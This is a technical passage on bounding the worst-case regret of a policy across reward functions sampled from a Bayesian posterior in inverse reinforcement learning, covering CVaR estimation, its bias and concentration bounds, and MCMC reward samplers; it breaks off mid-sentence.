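# Estimating worst-case value misalignment from a finite sample of reward functions

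## The loss of a policy under many possible reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward at each step. A reward function assigns these rewards and so defines what counts as doing well. A policy is a rule for how the system acts in each situation. A policy's expected return is the total reward the system collects by following it, averaged over the chance events in the environment, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

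A policy's return depends on the reward function, and nobody has written down the right one for a system that should serve people's actual goals. Engineers infer it from evidence such as human demonstrations, which usually fits many candidates. One way to judge a policy before deploying it is to score it under a large sample of those candidates and measure how badly it does under the worst of them. But the candidates under which it does worst are often rare, so a finite sample may contain very few of them.

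Regret is the usual score for a policy under a reward function $R$. It is the best return any policy could achieve under $R$, minus the return of the policy being scored.

$$\text{regret} = V^*(R) - V_{\text{policy}}(R)$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when no policy could do better under $R$. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the same gap to define alignment, counting a policy as aligned to within a tolerance ε if its return from every starting state is at most ε below the best achievable return. Regret under the true reward function therefore directly measures value misalignment.

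### Why the evidence leaves many candidates

In the early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised the problem that many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. The all-zero reward function is always one of them, since every policy earns the same reward under it.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function each kind of data fails to detect, even in unlimited quantity. For example, demonstrations cannot reveal potential shaping, which roughly means adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving. This ambiguity is harmless here because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so regret does not change.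 Other ambiguities cause problems when the environment changes. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, demonstrations in one environment do not constrain the action's expected reward in another environment wherever its effects differ.

Comparisons, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better, also leave the reward function partly undetermined. Answers from a person who never errs reveal an ordering but not how much better one behaviour is than another. Noisy answers can be more informative because the error rate depends on the size of the difference, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies on unlimited data and on knowing the exact form of the noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the standard model of preferences fails to identify the reward function in tasks that can end early. Two reward functions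 that differ by a constant at every step give identical preference probabilities, yet one may favour finishing quickly and the other lingering.

### From a posterior to a list of losses

Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and attach probabilities to them. Call each candidate a reward hypothesis. The posterior is the probability distribution over reward hypotheses after seeing the data $D$, and Bayes' rule gives it as

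$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability before seeing any data and $P(D \mid R)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if $R$ were true. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a common likelihood for demonstrations, in which the demonstrator picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

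$$\frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions $b$. The number $c$ expresses trust in the demonstrator, whose actions are random at $c = 0$ and approach optimal as $c$ grows. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) lists preferences and hand-written approximate reward functions, as well as demonstrations, as sources for a posterior.

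The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so a Markov chain that moves from one reward hypothesis to the next supplies draws $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each draw one finds the best policy under $R_i$, evaluates the fixed policy under $R_i$ and subtracts:

$$Z_i = V^*(R_i) - V_{\text{policy}}(R_i).$$

Each reward function, however complicated, now corresponds to one number, and the question about misalignment is about the upper tail of the distribution of $Z$.

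The hypotheses need a common scale because doubling a reward function doubles every regret without changing which policies are optimal. Brown and Niekum therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This normalization is a convention, and a different one would give $Z$ a different tail.

Suppose a delivery robot's demonstrations all come from streets without flower beds, but it must now work where the short route crosses one. It has only two possible policies, taking the short route or the long one. The reward for a delivery is 10, minus a time penalty of 1 for the short route or 3 for the long one. The three reward hypotheses differ in the penalty for trampling a flower bed, which the demonstrations give no information about.

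| Cost of trampling | Posterior probability | Return, short | Return, long | Regret, short | Regret, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.03 | −11 | 7 | 18 | 0 |

Average regret is 0.54 for the short route and 1.57 for the long one, so on average the robot should trample. But the largest regret is 18 for the short route and only 2 for the long one, so the long route is better in the worst case.

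### Value at risk, conditional value at risk and the maximum

Two measures from finance lie between the average and the maximum. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the loss, the smallest $z$ for which $P(Z \le z)$ is at least α. At α = 0.9, the short route has a VaR of 0, because its regret is zero with probability 0.97, and the long route has a VaR of 2. The possible loss of 18 affects neither value. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, regard this as a very serious defect, because VaR stays the same whether the losses beyond it are slightly worse or overwhelming.

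Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. With α = 0.9, the worst tenth for the short route has probability 0.03 at regret 18 and 0.07 at regret 0, so its CVaR is (0.03 × 18) / 0.10 = 5.4. The long route's CVaR is 2. The long route is therefore better by CVaR, but by a smaller margin than by maximum regret.

Many texts define CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR. This works for a continuous distribution but fails when individual loss values have positive probability. For the short route, the losses strictly above VaR average 18 and the losses at or above it average 0.54, but neither set of losses covers exactly a tenth of the posterior. Rockafellar and Uryasev solve this by including only as much of the probability at VaR as is needed to fill the tail.

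A formula from their earlier paper does the splitting automatically. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{E[(Z - t)_+]}{1 - \alpha} \right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Think of $t$ as a trial threshold. Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $P(Z > t)/(1 - \alpha)$ times that amount. As long as more than 1 − α of the probability lies above $t$, the reduction wins and the total falls. Past that point the total rises, so the minimum is at VaR. For the short route at α = 0.9, $t = 0$ gives 0.54 / 0.1 = 5.4, $t = 10$ gives 12.4 and $t = 18$ gives 18.

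A sample of reward functions is nothing but lumps, each with probability 1/N. For this reason Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, work with the minimisation form, written for returns instead of losses and so with the signs reversed. On a sample, the expectation becomes an average:

$$\min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{N(1 - \alpha)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (Z_i - t)_+ \right\}.$$

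This is piecewise linear in $t$, with corners at the sampled losses, so it is enough to try each sampled loss as $t$, as Javed and colleagues point out. The result is the plug-in estimator, which is the CVaR of the sample. With α = 0.99 and N = 1,000, it is the mean of the ten largest losses. With N = 250, the tail holds 2.5 draws, so the estimator adds the two largest losses to half of the third and divides by 2.5. With N = 100 or fewer, it is the largest loss in the sample.

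One could avoid probabilities altogether by taking the maximum loss over all conceivable reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do something similar in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They have no distribution over the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback, so they make the choice that minimizes the largest loss over that set. They acknowledge that even this choice may have a worst-case loss too large to accept, in which case one must collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

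The maximum is even less useful with a Bayesian posterior of the kind above. The likelihood is positive under every reward hypothesis, so no demonstration rules one out, and the maximum over hypotheses with positive probability stays the same no matter how many demonstrations there are.

Brown and Niekum use a driving simulator to show that a worst-case bound can mislead when it ignores how probable each reward function is. The bound puts all the reward weight on the one feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration. With a single demonstration of safe driving, the bound was 5.51 for a policy that never hit anything but preferred the right-hand lane, and 4.11 for a policy that deliberately aimed at other cars. It rated the safe policy as worse because the lane features were active far more often than the collision feature. A bound on the 0.95-VaR from posterior samples put the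 two in the right order, at 0.85 for the safe policy and 2.44 for the dangerous one. The comparison is a little unfair to worst-case reasoning in general, since this bound also ignores what the demonstrated actions imply about the weights, and a maximum over a feasible set could be tighter.

The tradeoff is that CVaR can be small even when a severe loss is possible, if that loss is improbable enough. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loss of $r$ that occurs with probability $p$ below 1 − α, and is otherwise zero, has a CVaR of only $rp/(1 - \alpha)$. At α = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 with probability one in 100,000 has a CVaR of 1. Anyone who finds that loss intolerable at any probability needs a higher α or a different measure. CVaR also requires probabilities for the candidate reward functions,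 whereas the maximum loss requires only a list of them.

### Three sources of error

An estimate of CVaR from sampled reward functions can be wrong because there are too few draws, because the draws come from the wrong distribution, or because the set of hypotheses omits the truth. Write $\hat{C}_N$ for the estimate from N draws and $C(\cdot)$ for the exact CVaR under a distribution. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the draws really come from, $P$ the correct posterior over the hypotheses under consideration, and $P^+$ the correct posterior over a set wide enough to include the truth. Then

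$$\hat{C}_N - C(P^+) = [\hat{C}_N - C(Q)] + [C(Q) - C(P)] + [C(P) - C(P^+)].$$

Only the bracket containing $\hat{C}_N$ shrinks as N grows. This bracket can be large because, at α = 0.99, only about one draw in a hundred falls in the tail.

$Q$ can differ from $P$ for several reasons. The Markov chain may not have settled into the posterior, a handful of trained reward models may not represent a posterior at all, and inaccurate values of $Z_i$ similarly distort the losses. The likelihood may also be wrong. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), the standard models of how behaviour relates to preferences amount to noisy optimality and will be incorrect in most situations. Brown and Niekum tested one such mistake in a grid world, with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. Their VaR bounds were accurate for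 values of $c$ above 1 and up to 10. At $c = 50$, which treats the demonstrations as almost perfect, the bounds often fell below the true regret, and a longer run would have made the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

An omitted hypothesis is harder to notice. In the driving simulator, the car's state recorded whether it was tailgating, but the reward hypotheses used only six features, one for each of five lanes and one for collisions. If the true objective penalised tailgating, no draw could include that penalty. The grid-world trials don't test for this error either, because the true reward came from the same family as the hypotheses, which made the last bracket zero by construction.

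### Two test distributions

Measuring the sampling error requires losses with a known CVaR. The test cases throughout, both at α = 0.99, are an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that $P(Z > z) = e^{-z}$, and a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2.5, so that $P(Z > z) = z^{-2.5}$ for $z$ above 1. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives the formulas used for the true values below.

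| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index ξ | 0 | 0.4 |
| VaR at level α | −ln(1 − α) | (1 − α)^(−0.4) |
| CVaR at level α | VaR + 1 | VaR × 2.5/1.5 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 4.61 | 6.31 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 5.61 | 10.52 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 7.91 | 26.41 |

The tail index ξ measures how heavy a tail is. It is zero for exponential decay and positive for power-law decay, where it equals one divided by the exponent. Going from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% adds 2.3 to the exponential CVaR but multiplies the Pareto CVaR by 2.5.

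Regret under bounded rewards has a maximum, so neither distribution can describe it exactly. They represent two ways losses might behave below that maximum. The worst 0.1% of losses contribute a quarter of the CVaR at 0.99 in the Pareto case and 14% in the exponential case. About three in four samples of size 300 contain no losses from this worst 0.1%.

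## Averaging the worst of N independent draws

Suppose the N reward functions are independent draws from the posterior and the loss under each is exact. Real samples are usually less informative because a Markov chain produces correlated draws, so the sample sizes below are best cases. With α = 0.99 and N = 2,000, the plug-in estimator averages the worst 20 losses and uses the other 1,980 only to find where the tail begins.

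### Why the estimate runs low

The true VaR is $v$, and the plug-in estimator minimizes $\Phi_N(t)$ over $t$, where $\Phi_N(t)$ is $t$ plus the sample average of $(Z_i - t)_+/(1-\alpha)$.

For any $t$ fixed in advance, the average of $\Phi_N(t)$ over all possible samples equals the function whose minimum is the true CVaR. In particular, $\Phi_N(v)$ averages to exactly the CVaR. But $v$ is unknown, so the estimator uses whichever $t$ gives this particular sample its lowest value, and that lowest value cannot exceed $\Phi_N(v)$. Hence

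$$E\big[\min_t \Phi_N(t)\big] \le E[\Phi_N(v)] = \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z),$$

and the estimate is never too high on average, whatever the loss distribution.

The effect is easiest to see at N = 100, where the estimate is the largest loss in the sample. For the exponential test distribution, the true CVaR is 5.61. The estimate averages 5.19 and is too low in 69% of samples. For the Pareto distribution, the true value is 10.52. The estimate averages 9.41, has a median of only 7.32, and is too low in 76% of samples.

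For larger N the size of the bias follows from the shape of $\Phi_N$ near $v$, which is roughly a parabola. Its curvature is $f(v)/(1-\alpha)$, where $f(v)$ is the probability density of the loss at VaR. Its slope at $v$ depends on how many draws happen to land above $v$. The slope is zero on average and has variance $\alpha/(N(1-\alpha))$. A parabola with slope $s$ and curvature $c$ at some point reaches a minimum $s^2/(2c)$ below its value there, so on average

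$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{\alpha}{2N f(v)}.$$

This is of order 1/N, so doubling the sample halves it. At N = 2,000 it is −0.025 in the exponential case and −0.062 in the Pareto case, both less than 1% of the CVaR.

Manistre and Hancock (2008) advise in *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”* that the bias is usually much smaller than the sampling error. (CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is the actuaries' name for the CVaR of a continuous loss.) This holds for the test distributions at N = 2,000. At N = 100 the bias is harder to ignore, and heavy tails make it worse.

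### The standard error

$\Phi_N$ is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in $t$ has only the second-order effect just described. To first order, the estimate therefore equals $\Phi_N(v)$, which is a constant plus the average of N independent terms, $(Z_i - v)_+/(1-\alpha)$. The variance of $\Phi_N(v)$ is the variance of one such term divided by N.

The excess $(Z - v)_+$ is zero with probability α. With probability 1 − α it is positive, and then its mean is CVaR − VaR and its variance is that of the losses in the tail. Splitting the variance into the part within the tail and the part due to being in the tail or not gives

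$$\text{Var}\big[(Z-v)_+\big] = (1-\alpha)\,\text{Var}(Z \mid Z > v) + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\text{CVaR} - \text{VaR})^2.$$

Dividing by $N(1-\alpha)^2$ produces the large-sample formula in Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{C}_N) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(Z \mid Z > \text{VaR}) + \alpha(\text{CVaR} - \text{VaR})^2}{N(1-\alpha)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of draws in the tail. The first term in the numerator reflects the usual uncertainty from averaging that many losses. Manistre and Hancock attribute the second term to VaR, which also has to be estimated from the sample, so uncertainty about where the tail begins adds to uncertainty about its average. At N = 2,000, the number of draws above the true VaR has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.4.

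| At α = 0.99 | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of losses in the tail | 1 | 88.5 |
| (CVaR − VaR)² | 1 | 17.7 |
| Standard error of CVaR, N = 2,000 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| The same as a share of CVaR | 6% | 22% |
| Draws for a 5% standard error of CVaR | 2,500 | 38,000 |
| Draws for a 5% standard error of the mean loss | 400 | 320 |

The last row shows that a distribution whose mean loss is easier to estimate can have a tail that is much harder to estimate. The Pareto mean is slightly easier to estimate than the exponential mean, but the Pareto CVaR needs about 120 times as many draws as the Pareto mean, while the exponential CVaR needs about six times as many as the exponential mean.

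For a power-law tail, the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$. In the Pareto case, the relative standard error is about $0.98/\sqrt{m}$, where $m = N(1-\alpha)$ is the expected number of tail draws. A 5% error therefore takes about 383 tail draws at any high α, or 383,000 draws in total at α = 0.999. The exponential needs only about 13,000 draws in total at that level, because its CVaR grows with α while the spread of its tail stays the same.

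CVaR is convenient because every quantity in its variance formula can be estimated from the tail of the sample. The variance formula for VaR contains the density $f(v)$, which Manistre and Hancock note can be very hard to estimate far out in a distribution.

The plug-in estimator is also an L-statistic, a weighted average of sorted observations. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of L-statistics to limit, with high confidence, the tail risk of a language model's outputs when an automatic scorer replaces human judges. Its losses come from model outputs instead of reward hypotheses, but it also relies on weighted averages of quantiles.

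### When the normal approximation fails

Reporting the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors as a 95% upper bound assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value. With 20 tail draws, this assumption is usable in the exponential case but poor in the Pareto case.

A sixth of the Pareto CVaR comes from the worst one in 2,000 reward hypotheses, and 37% of samples of size 2,000 contain none of these. But about one sample in 280 contains a loss above 200. That loss adds at least 10 to the average of the worst 20, which pushes the estimate to around 20, about four standard errors above the true value. A normal distribution would produce such an error about once in 30,000 samples. A typical estimate is somewhat low, which balances these rare overshoots.

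The standard error is estimated from the same sample as the average. If that sample happens to miss the large losses, both are too small, so the interval is too narrow and centered too low. More data corrects this slowly. The usual guarantee that the error of the normal approximation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ requires a finite third moment (the average of $Z^3$), which a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5 doesn't have.

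The approximation fails for heavier tails. *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010) explains that the plug-in estimator has a normal limit only if the loss has a finite second moment. For a Pareto distribution, this means a tail index ξ below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1 the CVaR is finite but the variance is not, and at 1 or above the CVaR is infinite too. Even while the variance is finite, lowering the Pareto exponent from 2.5 to 2.1, which raises ξ from 0.4 to about 0.48, increases the number of draws needed for a 5% standard error from 38,000 to about 200,000. In the paper's simulations with ξ at 2/3 and 3/4, the plug-in estimator underestimated the CVaR, which the paper calls a well-known phenomenon.

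Regret under bounded rewards always has a finite variance, so the normal limit applies, but it may become accurate only at impractically large sample sizes. This can happen if the largest possible regret is far above anything in the sample, because the losses may then follow a power law over the whole range that the sample covers. Whether this happens depends on ξ, which has to be estimated from the same few tail draws.

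Manistre and Hancock recommend checking the variance formula by simulation for each application. For reward functions, one could draw many separate batches and compare the spread of their CVaR estimates with what the formula predicts. The check is worth doing, but the estimates will be similar if all the batches miss the same rare hypotheses.

### An upper bound on value at risk from the sorted losses

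The sample gives an upper bound on VaR with almost no assumptions about the loss distribution. For a continuous loss, each draw falls below the true VaR with probability α, so the number of draws below it has a binomial distribution with N trials, whatever the shape of the tail. If $k$ is large enough that $k$ or more draws are very unlikely to fall below VaR, then the $k$-th smallest loss, $Y_k$, is an upper bound with high confidence.

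Brown and Niekum bound the VaR of regret over sampled reward functions this way. They replace the binomial distribution with a normal one and choose

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. At α = 0.99 and N = 2,000 this gives k = 1,987, so the bound is the 14th largest loss.

The formula slightly overstates the probability that $Y_k$ is at or above VaR. This happens only when at most $k-1$ draws fall below VaR, but Brown and Niekum's sum also counts the case of exactly $k$. The exact binomial probability is about 93.5% for the 1,987th loss and about 96% for the 1,988th.

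With small samples the error matters more. At N = 100 the formula gives k = 101, and a sample of 100 has no 101st loss. At N = 152 it returns the sample maximum, but the maximum of 152 draws exceeds the 0.99-VaR with probability only 78%. The exact condition is simple, because the maximum fails as a bound only when every draw lands below VaR. That has probability $\alpha^N$, so a bound with confidence 1 − δ exists when

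$$\alpha^N \le \delta.$$

Bounding the α-quantile of the loss from above with 95% confidence takes 59 draws for α = 0.95, 299 for α = 0.99 and 2,995 for α = 0.999. With fewer draws, no sampled loss is a valid bound.

These numbers are small because the binomial argument is exact. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) derives another interval for VaR that also requires no knowledge of the distribution's parameters, but it starts from an inequality that bounds the whole distribution function at once. At α = 0.99, this interval needs about 74,000 draws for 95% confidence. A little of the difference arises because the interval is two-sided, but most of it comes from the general inequality.

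However, an upper bound on VaR can be lower than CVaR. At N = 2,000, the 14th largest Pareto loss is typically about 7.4, which is a sensible bound on the VaR of 6.31 but well below the CVaR of 10.52.

### Guarantees for CVaR at a fixed sample size

No equally assumption-free upper bound exists for CVaR. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss of one million to any loss distribution raises its CVaR at α = 0.99 by about 10,000, but the new loss never appears in 82% of samples of size 2,000. In those cases, a method that uses only the sample cannot distinguish the modified distribution from the original, so every guarantee must rule out the modified distribution by assumption. The simplest assumption is a known maximum loss $b$.

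For regret, $b$ is often known. Under Brown and Niekum's normalization, with each reward feature between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, this limit is 20.

Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller turned a known maximum into a bound on CVaR in 2019. With confidence 1 − δ, the true distribution function lies nowhere more than

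$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

below the sample's. The worst distribution allowed by this takes a share ε of the probability from the smallest losses and puts it at $b$. Its CVaR is the upper bound. When ε is less than 1 − α, the bound is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, b + (1-\alpha-\varepsilon)A}{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is the average of the worst 1 − α − ε share of the sample. When ε is larger than that, the bound is simply $b$.

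At N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.027, almost three times the tail probability of 0.01. The bound on regret is therefore 20, the largest regret possible, even if every sampled regret is zero. The bound drops below 20 only after about 15,000 draws, and reducing the weight on $b$ to a tenth of the tail takes about 1.5 million draws.

The original paper stated that the upper bound did not depend on $b$, the upper limit of the loss. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound does depend on $b$, but not on the lower limit of the loss. The correction matters a good deal for misalignment, since regret's lower limit is always zero and its upper limit may be far above anything observed.

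An older bound, by David Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, scales better with the tail probability. For continuous losses between 0 and $b$, it says that with confidence 1 − δ

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \hat{C}_N + b\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\alpha)}}.$$

At N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, the square root is 1.01. The margin of error is as wide as the range of possible losses, so the guarantee is again uninformative. Reducing the margin to 5% of the range takes about 820,000 draws.

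*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives a bound that is tighter when the sampled losses are small. The proof uses a new random variable whose mean is the CVaR, so inequalities for ordinary averages apply. The main part of the bound's margin shrinks as the sample CVaR shrinks, but another part does not. For a single fixed policy at N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, that other part is 1.78 times $b$, even when every sampled loss is zero.

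Some of this width comes from the inequalities rather than the data. If all 2,000 losses are zero, the binomial argument shows with 95% confidence that a positive loss has probability at most 0.15%, so the CVaR is at most 0.15$b$ even if every positive loss equals $b$. General inequalities also have to cover samples that aren't all zeros, and their authors choose constants that are easy to prove. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound as very sharp in practice, which is plausible at moderate levels such as α = 0.9, but the bound needs many more draws at α = 0.99.

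### Guarantees without a maximum loss

Other results replace the maximum with an assumption about how quickly the tail decays. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, treat light tails, which decay at least exponentially, and heavy tails separately. For light tails they show that the probability of an error larger than $x$ in the plug-in estimate is at most

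$$6\exp\left(-\frac{c\,N x^2 (1-\alpha)^2}{2(\sigma^2 + v^2)}\right)$$

for moderate $x$, with a slower exponential decay for large errors. Here σ describes the spread of the loss and $v$ is its VaR. The constant $c$ depends on the distribution, including its density near VaR.

The formula shows how accuracy improves with N, but it cannot be evaluated for a real set of reward functions because σ, the VaR and $c$ are not known in advance. The earlier CVaR bound of Kolla and colleagues has the same problem and covers only overestimates, which matter less than underestimates to someone worried about hidden misalignment.

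Both papers also assume a continuous loss with a strictly increasing distribution function. Regret often violates this assumption because a policy can be optimal under many reward hypotheses, which gives zero regret a positive probability.

For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of $|Z|^p$ is below a known number $u$, for some known $p$ above 1 and at most 2. They then change the estimator. The $i$-th draw counts towards the tail average only if it is below a cutoff

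$$B_i = \left(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/p},$$

which rises as the sample grows. This stops one enormous draw from dominating the estimate. For estimating misalignment, however, the enormous draws are the ones that matter. In the Pareto test case with p = 2, u = 5 and δ = 0.05, the cutoff is below VaR for the first 23 draws, so none of them can count at all, and it reaches only 58 by the 2,000th. Truncation lowers the average estimate by about 1.1, or 11% of the true CVaR. The plug-in estimator's own bias at that sample size is 0.06. A truncated estimate may well be better for comparing options under noise, but it is a poor choice for an upper limit on harm unless one adds the missing part back.

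The most recent theory returns to the plain plug-in estimator. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume that the loss is never negative and that the average of $Z^{1+\lambda}$ is at most $M$, for some λ between 0 and 1. They do not need continuity. With confidence 1 − δ, they state, the estimate falls short of the true CVaR by at most

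$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

When λ = 1, the second moment is bounded and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. When λ = 1/2, the variance may be infinite and the error shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

For the Pareto test distribution, λ = 1 and M = 5 give a possible shortfall of 19.2 at N = 2,000 and 95% confidence. The true CVaR is 10.52, and 1.645 standard errors is 3.8. Reducing the possible shortfall to 5% of the CVaR would take about 2.7 million draws. These figures are rough because the proof ends with an unspecified constant in place of the 2.

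Mulumudi and colleagues state a bound of the same form for overestimates. For the plain estimator, this bound cannot hold at every confidence level, because one huge draw can raise the average, and under a power law the chance of such a draw falls only as a power of its size. The bound on underestimates, which is the one a safety assessment depends on, avoids this problem because losses cannot fall below zero.

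The bound still requires λ and $M$, and we cannot verify either from the sample. Adding the one-in-10,000 loss of one million raises the average of $Z^2$ by 100 million, but most samples do not include that loss. Choosing $M$, like choosing $b$, therefore means making a claim about unseen reward hypotheses.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this slow rate in general when choosing the candidate with the smallest CVaR. For every procedure, there is some distribution satisfying the moment assumption on which its error shrinks no faster than $N^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. This bound concerns the worst distribution in a very broad class, so a particular posterior over reward functions may be much easier. They also show that, under heavy tails, changing a single draw can sometimes reverse the choice.

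Mulumudi and colleagues extend both the guarantee and the lower limit to dependent draws, provided that the dependence between two draws fades exponentially with the distance between them in the sequence. The rate has the same form, with N replaced by N/ln N, which is about 263 for 2,000 draws. The bound also contains a constant that depends on how fast the dependence fades and can be very large for a slowly moving chain, so 2,000 dependent draws are not simply equivalent to 263 independent ones.

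## Reward functions drawn by a Markov chain

Samplers for reward functions produce dependent draws because they make each draw by slightly changing the one before it. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this method in 2007 as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, called "inverse" because it infers rewards from behaviour. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, starts from a vector of reward weights $w$ and repeats five steps.

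1. Pick a random neighbour of $w$ on a grid of possible weights as the proposal $w'$. (Brown and Niekum modified this step to keep the weights normalized.)
2. Find the best achievable return after each available action in the demonstrated states, as if $w'$ were the true reward function.
3. Use these returns to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, $P(D \mid w')$, and multiply it by the prior $P(w')$.
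4. Move to $w'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at $w$.
5. Record the current weights, even if they have not changed.

The probability of moving is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(D \mid w')\,P(w')}{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}\right).$$

In the delivery example, suppose the sampler proposes one of the other two trampling costs with equal probability. A cost of 0 has posterior probability 0.60 and a cost of 20 has 0.03, so the sampler accepts a proposed move from 0 to 20 with probability 0.03/0.60 = 0.05. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, the chain moves equally often in each direction, since 0.60 × ½ × 0.05 = 0.03 × ½ × 1, and it spends 3% of its steps at a cost of 20, which matches the posterior probability.

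Step 2 takes most of the computing time. The likelihood compares each demonstrated action with its alternatives, and the value of an alternative depends on the best way to act afterwards, so every proposal requires solving a new planning problem. Brown and Niekum note that the solver can start from the previous proposal's policy, which usually needs only a few updates. This is fast enough for their grid worlds of 81 squares, but in an Atari game played from screen images, planning means training a reinforcement learning agent. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that a single draw takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate 100,000 draws would take over a century, and a chain's steps cannot be computed in parallel because each one depends on the last.

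### Samplers that avoid the planning problem

Brown, Coleman and colleagues' method, Bayesian REX, replaces demonstrated actions with preferences between whole demonstrations. A neural network trained in advance turns each screen image into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If $\Phi_i$ is the total of the features over demonstration $i$, its return is $w^\top \Phi_i$. The likelihood is

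$$P(\text{preferences} \mid w) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_i} + e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}},$$

where the product runs over the pairs in which $j$ is the preferred demonstration, and β expresses trust in the preferences.

This formula can be evaluated without knowing the optimal policy. The network stays fixed while the chain runs, so the program computes each $\Phi_i$ once and stores it. With 12 demonstrations, scoring a proposal takes 768 multiplications and a little other arithmetic. Using 66 preferences, Bayesian REX produced 100,000 draws in about five minutes on a laptop.

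Computing a fixed policy's return takes just as little computation, because the return equals $w^\top \Phi_{\text{policy}}$, where $\Phi_{\text{policy}}$ is the policy's expected feature totals. Regret takes more, because finding the best achievable return under each $w$ still requires planning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues bound the return instead. Computing regret requires solving a planning problem for every draw kept, though no longer for every proposal.

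The method also needs different data. In small grid worlds, Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared the regret of policies learned by ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from optimal demonstrations with that of policies learned by Bayesian REX from the same number of ranked random demonstrations. With two demonstrations, regret averaged 0.044 for the ordinary method and 1.779 for Bayesian REX, which had only one comparison to learn from. With ten, the averages were about the same, at 0.020 and 0.019. When both methods were given more than five demonstrations, all of them optimal, the ordinary method did significantly better.

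A different shortcut keeps the demonstrations and reverses the calculation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose the values $Q(s,a)$ of actions directly and then derive the rewards that would produce them:

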